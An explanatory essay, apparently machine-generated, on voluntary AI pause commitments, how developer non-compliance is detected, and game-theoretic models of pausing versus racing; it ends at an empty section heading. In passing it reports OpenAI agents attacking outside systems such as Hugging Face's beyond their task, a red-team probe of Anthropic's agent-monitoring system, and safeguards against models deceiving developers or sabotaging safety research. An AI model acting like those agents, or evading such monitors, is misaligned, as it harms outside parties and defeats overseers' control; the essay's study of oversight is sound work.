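# How non-compliant AI developers change what committed developers should do under voluntary pauses and safety commitments

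## Voluntary AI safety commitments and the developers outside them

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have publicly promised to pause, slow down or add safeguards if those systems become dangerous. These commitments are voluntary, meaning no law or court enforces them. Other companies have made no such promise, and a company that has made one may still break it. All of them compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, so a company that keeps its promise may fall behind one that never made any, and the danger it hoped to prevent may still come from the rival's system.

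A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at the time. Reporters often call these companies "frontier labs", as in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX). Training is the long computation that produces a model, and deployment is its release to users. A safety commitment can cover either stage or both.

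A committed developer here is an AI company that has publicly promised to pause, slow down or add safeguards under stated conditions, and intends to keep that promise. A non-compliant developer has either made no such promise or made one and does not keep it. Voluntary commitments are usually not backed by law, so a non-compliant developer has not necessarily broken one.

### Pauses, if-then policies and accords

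The simplest commitment is a pause, in which a developer stops training or deploying more capable models for a set time or until some condition is met. Developers can pause alone or together. Pacing is milder and means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it.

Under an if-then policy, a developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous and promises to have specific safeguards in place by the time a model reaches it. If the safeguards aren't ready by then, the developer stops. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, it will not release that model until it has filters that block such requests and security that keeps thieves from copying the model. This kind of promise is attractive because it demands little until the danger is near, but the developer then has to keep it when the model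 is most valuable and rivals are probably close behind.

In a joint accord, several developers sign the same text, so each knows what the others have promised and the public can hold them all to one standard. But the text does not by itself create a penalty for breaking it, and it does not bind companies that don't sign. A developer defects if it goes ahead when an agreement or a shared norm calls for restraint, and it can defect from a norm without having signed anything.

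### From the 2023 letter to the employees' statement

The first widely known request for a pause came from outside the companies. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and to spend the time writing shared safety protocols with outside experts. The request was narrower than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which the institute published nine days later, explained that AI research in general could continue and that existing products could stay on the market.

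Two conditions in the letter concern developers that might not join the pause. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. They did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time. They also did not ask any particular company to pause first, so a developer could accept the whole letter and still say it would stop when the others did.

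No such pause followed. Six months later Max Tegmark, the physicist who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not halted because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". He also said he had not expected the letter to stop them. His explanation is an organiser's judgement, and it does not establish whether the executives wanted to stop but felt they could not, or disagreed that stopping was necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later gave a reason of the second kind, discussed below.

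On 19 September 2023, the same month as Tegmark's interview, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, binding itself without waiting for other developers to do the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the central commitment as a promise to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both, whenever the company's ability to build stronger models outran its ability to meet the matching safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* uses "scaling" to mean any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms, so the company could not avoid the commitment by finding a better training method.

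Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Biosafety officers can look up which pathogens belong at the top level, but Anthropic had no such list for models that nobody had yet built. It left the higher levels to be defined later and compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it". This was hard to avoid, but it meant that the company would keep writing the terms of its own commitment while competing. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy, according to a copy of its updates page at Longterm Wiki.

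Anthropic adopted the 2023 policy unilaterally, hoping to lead by example, and said that it would like every frontier developer to have one. By summer 2026, many people in the industry doubted that example was enough. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement prompted by the prospect of automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories feared that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

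The employees wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberate pacing, so that developers could slow down together if the need arose. They did not ask their own companies to slow down. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government became involved.

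### September 2026

The heads of the companies adopted the employees' phrase two months later. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about the threat to humanity, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He said explicitly that this did not mean halting training. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones and the extra time would have been wasted. By 2026 he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

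His plan has three steps, which differ mainly in how many parties must agree:

- A single company can take the first. It gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected legal difficulties here and wanted government support.
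- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Support for the essay came within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in the early afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening. Berkowitz adds that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but this is wrong for 2023, when Musk signed the pause letter.

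These were general endorsements, and nobody named a speed, a date or a capability at which to slow down. Altman promised that OpenAI, too, would admit embedded evaluators. ABC News reported that he also said OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws or for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Later that month, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

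The same day, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, and other technology figures objected that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Sacks also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, he would regard the whole affair as a bid for regulation that favours incumbents. Berkowitz saw no comparable change in attitude in China.

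Amodei had conceded part of this in the essay itself, writing that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because beyond that point the projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. A developer's lead is the time its rivals would need to reach its present capabilities. If, for example, the lead is nine months and pacing delays the developer by twelve, the rival ends up three months ahead. A developer can only estimate its lead, because the lead depends on facts about its rivals that it cannot know for certain.

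### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The promises took written form on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has adopted for AI in general.) The document is one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

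1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
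3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Deutscher (2026) noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already followed several of the practices. The four layers cover how a company supervises its models. None requires it to slow down or stop, although four of the signing companies had endorsed pacing less than three weeks earlier.

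The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text leaves room for turning the steps into law later, but Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, found no penalties or timeline in it. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies technology and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the risks. Even Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

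Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the signatories agreed on the text, but Stan reports that neither company signed. Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence did not sign either, although leaders of both had signed the employees' statement in July.

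All six signatories are American companies, so every Chinese developer is outside the commitments, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. These three publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Open-weight developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, did not sign either, though Meta and Nvidia, which have also released open weights, did. A pause has limited effect on open-weight models because a developer can stop work on its next model but cannot recall copies of those it has published. On bringing China in, Trump told reporters on the day of the signing that he had not wanted to do much with Beijing because the United States was ahead: "Why would I want to do anything?"

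A missing signature is weak evidence about a company's conduct, because Microsoft may use all four controls without having signed and a signatory may neglect them. The list does show that a signatory can carry out the accord in full while capable rivals, in the United States and abroad, have no obligation to do the same.

### Payoffs, best responses and Nash equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations like this one, where the result of each party's choice depends on what others choose. A payoff is a number that represents how much a party values an outcome, counting everything it cares about. A party's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every party is playing a best response, so none can gain by changing its own choice alone.

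Two tables of diners sit in a small, echoing restaurant, and each table can talk quietly or loudly. The invented numbers below are your table's payoffs; the other table's payoffs mirror them.

| | Other table quiet | Other table loud |
|---|---|---|
| **Your table quiet** | 3 | 1 |
| **Your table loud** | 4 | 2 |

If the other table is quiet, talking loudly makes your own conversation a little easier to follow, and you get 4 instead of 3. If the other table is loud, you have to be loud to hear anything, and you get 2 instead of 1. Loud is the best response either way for both tables, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to be loud and get 2 each, even though both would prefer to be quiet and get 3. Neither table would keep a promise to stay quiet under these payoffs unless breaking it also brought a penalty, such as shame or a reprimand from the waiter.

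If the room instead has good acoustics, shouting over a quiet neighbour gains you nothing and only tires you, so it is worth 2 instead of 4, while the other payoffs stay the same. Quiet is now the best response to quiet, and loud is still the best response to loud. This gives two equilibria, and a believable promise can be enough to reach the better one. But if the people at the other table will be loud whatever you do, your best response is still to be loud, as it was in the first room.

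AI developers resemble the diners only up to a point. Talking louder does not put the diners in danger, but a committed developer that speeds up in response to a reckless rival creates additional danger, and a catastrophe would harm that developer along with everyone else. Once its payoff includes that harm, matching the rival is no longer obviously its best response. A Nash equilibrium also describes only what parties with given payoffs have reason to do, not what a company owes to the people it might harm or to those who relied on its word. What developers who promised to stop should do if others will not is therefore a question about both incentives and duties.

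## What counts as non-compliance and how it is detected

A rival can be non-compliant because it broke a commitment or because it never made one. For a committed developer deciding whether to keep pausing, the rival's model is equally dangerous in both cases. The difference matters when judging whether the rival wronged anyone and whether to believe its future promises.

To decide whether a company has kept a promise, an outsider needs to know what it promised, what condition triggers the duty, whether that condition has been met, and what the company then did. A company may keep one promise but not another, for example by giving outside testers the access it promised while neglecting its pledge to protect its models from theft.

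### Forms of non-compliance

Take the earlier example of a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and suppose that the whole industry expects developers to add filters before releasing one. A developer can fail to comply in five ways:

- It never promises anything. It releases the model without filters and breaks no promise of its own.
- It promises and openly breaks the promise. It releases the model without filters and admits it, perhaps pointing to a rival that did the same.
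- It promises and quietly lapses. It releases the model without filters and doesn't mention the fact.
- It keeps to the letter under a weak reading. It blocks a few obvious phrases and counts this as the filters it promised.
- It rewrites the promise before it binds. A month before the release, it changes its policy so that filters become something it "may consider".

Now suppose a developer tests the model carefully, concludes that it cannot guide a novice, and releases it without filters. Critics who think the tests were too easy have an honest disagreement with the developer about how dangerous the model is. The developer may be wrong, and the model may do harm, but the developer has not broken its commitment. Outsiders cannot know the developer's motives, but they can check whether it fixed the test and the pass mark before seeing the results, and whether it published unfavorable results.

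In February 2026, OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, disagreed about what OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required for a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Both accepted OpenAI's decision to treat the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company chose that rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping the safeguards that the framework attaches to the rating, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (Fortune, 2026). It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.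 When a company resolves an ambiguity in its own favour just as a commitment would bind, it is hard to tell whether the company is interpreting the commitment or rewriting it.

The Midas Project also alleged a breach of California law, which has begun to give these policies some legal force. Large developers must publish a safety framework and face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. A developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within thirty days, so a company that expects to break a commitment has a reason to change it first.

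### Hard cases

DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer, has published no safety framework and did not sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which twenty companies eventually made in connection with the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. It is non-compliant in the sense used here, but it has broken no voluntary promise, and Chinese law requires some things of it, such as removing unlawful content and reporting it to the authorities. Mistral, another open-weight developer, has no framework either, but it signed the commitments and so has broken a promise to publish one. The two pose much the same problem for a committed developer that competes with them.

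Google published its safety reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro after releasing the model. It made the model publicly available as a "preview" on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. A six-page card followed three weeks later and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025), that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google's reply that it was honouring the commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google had not answered when Fortune (2025) asked about government testing in April.

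Of the Seoul commitments that the letter quotes, only the one on testing contains the words "before deploying". The one on public transparency has no deadline, so a late report follows a weak reading of that commitment rather than clearly breaking it. Google could also argue that a preview was not a full deployment. The lawmakers asked it to remove this ambiguity by defining deployment as the moment the public can use a model. The delay doesn't show that Google skipped any tests, but for several weeks nobody outside the company could confirm that it had done them.

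A developer that withdraws from a pledge with notice is compliant until the withdrawal takes effect. After that, rivals should plan as if it had never made the pledge. Whether the withdrawal wronged anyone depends on whether the developer had reserved the right to withdraw and on what others did because they believed the pledge.

### Was Anthropic's 2026 rewrite a revision or a breach?

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credits the company for announcing this before it had to choose between pausing and violating the old policy, but he still concludes that it broke promises people had relied on.

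His evidence is mostly what Anthropic's employees said while the old policy was in force. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, now Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence containing the words "we commit to pause". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Odysseus had his crew bind him. Habryka believes that Anthropic gained a good deal from these assurances, because people who might have objected to its work left it alone.

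Defenders of the change first note that the text always allowed for revisions. Hubinger now says he was describing where the lines stood and never claimed they would stay there. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite and was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, sees the change as a natural step for a living document. He thinks a company does not know enough about future models to choose binding rules wisely, and will sometimes bind itself to the wrong thing. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, says the company had expected more progress on policy and coordination by now. Anthropic also explained the change publicly and at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind that came without a clear justification.

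Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to think the old rule was bad, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic owed it to others to keep the rule, since people can be bound by promises they should not have made. Anthropic's right to revise the policy is a stronger defense. But if that right extends to deleting the central duty, then the 2023 policy only ever stated what Anthropic intended at the time, and its staff should not have defended it as a commitment. thezvi also reports that Karnofsky would not want the company to slow down merely because it could not prevent the theft of its models, even past a major capability threshold. This suggests that Anthropic dropped the duty partly because it expected to have to act on it.

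Anthropic therefore openly rewrote its promise before it constrained the company. This complied with the promise's text but disappointed an expectation that Anthropic's own employees had encouraged. Habryka thinks the company was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still answer for having promised it, and I find those views consistent. Rivals can conclude, without settling the question of blame, that a pledge its author can revise at will is worth less to them than its wording suggests.

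### The compliance record

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first large study of whether AI companies keep their promises. It covers eight commitments that companies made from 2023 onward on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. The researchers split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

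A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. This matters most for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because a careful company may keep its defences secret. Eleven companies scored zero on weight security, and the average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.) Some high scores are just as hard to interpret. Several companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they make no models that produce either.

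Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve signatories with a framework, six without, and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published related documents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts those two as failures too, for a total of eight out of twenty. The eight include all three Chinese signatories and companies from several other countries.

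A company can easily meet a requirement to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure what the companies promised, and many companies made few promises that an outsider could catch them breaking. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as serious as a pause.

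Companies also revise their promises, usually to weaken them. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of these frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the important changes, a reader of the company's own account of the revision would not learn what had changed or in which direction. This was true of 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. For 30% of the important changes, the account did not mention even the general subject. An AI model did the first round of coding and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Anthropic now publishes a marked-up text that shows every edit, while xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions.

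The newest broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index grades safety practice in general, so Anthropic could rank first even though the reviewers criticised it, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, for weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute, which also organised the 2023 pause letter, acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true.

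### What a rival can and cannot see

A committed developer has the same difficulty. It can test a rival's released models and, if the weights are open, examine them on its own computers. It can read the rival's reports and compare versions of its policies. It can also roughly estimate the rival's computing power from chip purchases, new data centres and their electricity supply. Outside evaluators sometimes publish findings, but most have tested models through an external interface shortly before release.

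None of this shows what a company is training now or how it uses unreleased models internally. A large data centre may be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. A promise not to release a model is therefore much easier to check than a promise not to train one. Breaches of internal safeguards may surface only when something goes wrong. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, experts quoted by Fortune (2026) questioned whether the company had properly implemented its own safeguards for large-scale internal use.

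This uncertainty affects even companies that would like to slow down. Martin observes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage.

### False alarms

A developer that watches for warning signs will sometimes suspect an honest rival. Suppose that 20% of rivals cheat on a pause, and that a warning sign, such as an unexpectedly strong release, appears for 80% of the cheats and 20% of the honest ones. An honest rival might trigger it by releasing a model that it finished training before the pause began. These numbers are invented. Among 100 rivals they give:

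| | Warning sign | No warning sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| All rivals | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Of the 32 rivals that show the sign, 16 are cheating, so a warning is correct only half the time. Most cheating rivals show the sign, but there are four times as many honest rivals, and some of them show it too. If only 5% of rivals cheated, a warning would be correct about 17% of the time.

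False alarms become more likely as the number of rivals grows. If five rivals are all keeping the pause and their warning signs are independent, the chance that at least one of them shows a warning sign is 67%. A developer that resumed training at the first warning would probably abandon a pause that everyone was keeping, and the others might then see its return to training as cheating.

Waiting for more evidence helps if the new evidence is independent of the old. A second, independent sign with the same error rates would raise the probability of cheating from 50% to 80%. If the first sign was a rumour, a news story based on it would not raise the probability. Waiting also delays the developer's response, which is serious if the rival is cheating and the developer's lead is short.

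### Embedded evaluators

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to pace development and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. With an employee's access, evaluators could look at training runs and internal uses that a rival cannot see, and ask staff about anything odd.

In the invented example, evaluators would help most by clearing honest developers. If they caught every cheat but wrongly flagged 20% of honest rivals, only 56% of their warnings would be correct. If they caught no more cheats than before but wrongly flagged only 2% of honest rivals, 91% would be correct. An evaluator who can confirm that a suspicious model finished training before the pause may therefore do more to sustain the pause than one who uncovers an extra violation.

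The trials so far have been small. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable for much of the analysis. Neither trial tested whether a company was keeping a promise to pause or slow down.

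Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a rule that companies may remove sensitive information from a report but not unfavourable findings. They mention checking pacing commitments only as a possible later use. Quarterly reports may be too slow for that purpose, since a rival could train for months before anyone outside the company read about it. Evaluators might instead tell the other participants immediately whether a company is still complying, without revealing technical details.

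Evaluators also need a promise precise enough to check. They can establish whether a filter is running or when a training run began, but not whether a company that "may consider" a pause has considered it enough. They will not end honest disagreements about danger, but they can report whether the company's stated reasons match its internal evidence.

The greatest limit on evaluators is that a company has to let them in. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to, and Musk and Nadella have expressed general support. A developer that intends to cheat has a reason to refuse, but an honest one may also refuse, to protect trade secrets or avoid legal trouble over what evaluators might find. A refusal is therefore a warning sign, but it can be a false alarm.

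## How one non-compliant rival changes the choice to pause

Racing is not always a committed developer's best response to a rival that is racing. Certainty that the rival will race can even be a reason to pause.

Three invented games show how a non-compliant rival changes the choice to pause. In each, two developers choose at the same time whether to pause or race (carry on at full speed). Each developer gets 4 if both pause, and only the other payoffs differ between games. All payoffs already include the risk of catastrophe. The committed developer's payoff comes first in each cell.

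### The prisoner's dilemma

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed developer pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Committed developer races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

These payoffs have the same structure as those in the echoing restaurant. Each developer does best by racing, whatever its rival does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to race, which gives each a payoff of 2.

A developer with these payoffs would race even if it fully trusted its rival to pause, though it may blame the rival for its decision. Proof that the rival is pausing would therefore not stop it from racing. For the pause to hold, someone has to change the payoffs, for example with fines, or the developers have to face the same choice repeatedly, so that each can punish a defection by racing later.

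### The stag hunt

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In this game, a developer's payoff from racing alone falls from 5 to 3, perhaps because the developer thinks it might lose control of what it builds.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed developer pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Committed developer races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

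Each developer now does best by doing whatever its rival does, so there are two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race.

Pausing is the better choice for the committed developer only if its rival is more than twice as likely to pause as to race. Let *p* be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing has an expected payoff of 4*p*, because it yields nothing if the rival races. Racing has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which requires *p* to be greater than 2/3. The threshold is above one half because, compared with racing, pausing loses 2 if the rival races and gains only 1 if the rival pauses.

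In the earlier example, one warning sign cut the chance that a rival was honest from 80% to 50%, which moves it below this threshold.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found a similar pattern in a model of two firms, each of which fears that the other may never be willing to stop. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. When trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring does not always help. If each firm can quickly see the other stop, each is tempted to wait for the other to go first. At moderate trust, this can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, unless detection is faster still.

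### A second rival

Now suppose the committed developer has two rivals and the pause works only if everyone joins. Pausing is worth 4 if both rivals pause and 0 otherwise, while racing is worth 3 if both pause and 2 otherwise. For pausing to be at least as good as racing, the probability that both rivals pause must still be at least 2/3. If they decide independently and each pauses with probability *p*, then *p*² must be at least 2/3, so *p* must be at least about 82%. With five rivals, *p* must be at least about 92%.

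If two rivals decide independently and each is 80% likely to pause, there is only a 64% chance that both will, which is below the 2/3 needed to justify pausing. A developer that would pause when facing either rival alone should therefore race when facing both. Rivals that answer to the same government may well pause or race together, however, and if they always did, a 2/3 chance of each pausing would still be enough.

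If one of the rivals is certain to race, the probability that everyone pauses is zero. Pausing then has a payoff of 0 and racing has a payoff of 2, however trustworthy the other rival is, so the cooperative equilibrium disappears. This result assumes that a pause is worthless unless everyone joins. A pause among most developers may keep some of its value, and the discussion below covers how many can stay out before that value is lost.

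### Chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. Both developers now do worst if they both race.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed developer pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Committed developer races** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

This game has two equilibria in which one developer pauses and the other races. In a third, each pauses at random half the time, so both race a quarter of the time. If the rival is certain to race, the committed developer gets 1 by pausing and 0 by racing, so it should pause. More generally, if the rival pauses with probability *p*, the committed developer expects 1 + 3*p* from pausing and 5*p* from racing, so pausing is better whenever the rival is more likely to race than to pause. Evidence of non-compliance therefore strengthens the case for pausing in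 this game, although it weakens that case in the stag hunt.

The committed developer would much rather be the one racing. The rival does best by convincing everyone that it will never stop. A developer known to give way may therefore encourage the recklessness it is trying to avoid.

### Which game does AI development resemble?

The heads of two leading AI companies have described something like a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh recount that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would not pause even if it knew that everyone else would. But these statements are only weak evidence of a stag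 hunt, because executives in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say such things if doing so might persuade their rivals to pause.

The type of game may also depend on the commitment. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Two developers could be in a stag hunt over filters, which each wants to add if the other does, but in a prisoner's dilemma over training.

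The argument for seeing the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma is that coming second would be a disaster. A LessWrong post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), quotes two people who hold this view before arguing against it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that being "months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Hunter Ash argued that AGI can't be restrained the way nuclear deterrence restrains nuclear weapons, because a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but building AGI and using it are the same act. A country that held back could not retaliate once its rival had succeeded. Trump takes a similar view of winning: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote him in *Superintelligence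 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and reply that at most one side can win and that it might not be the United States.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly every cognitive task, is self-defeating. It accepts the assumption behind the race, that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, the paper argues, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds or to steal its results. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. It could probably give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy at home.

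Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. (Their printed table matches their description only if the second state's payoff comes first in each cell.) By the same calculation as before, a state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. They infer that even far from perfect checks on compliance could keep both states from racing.

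In another of their examples, the threshold is much higher. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance it will lose control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If Americans consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, building it halves the chance of the worst outcome. This is still a stag hunt, because America would hold back if it were sure that China would too, but it would need to be more than 90% sure. People who disagree about how bad it is to come second can therefore agree that the game is a stag hunt and still disagree about whether to race.

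*The Manhattan Trap* should also be applied to companies with caution because Katzke and Futerman assume that states care above all about survival, so that winning has little value except as protection from a rival. On that assumption, almost any danger is enough to make mutual restraint better than racing alone. A company also wants the profits and prestige of winning, so the danger must be greater before it would rather pause. However, a company should fear coming second less than a state does, because it risks losing customers or going bankrupt rather than being conquered. The exception is a company that believes the winner will go on to control everyone else.

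### Danger and the size of the prize

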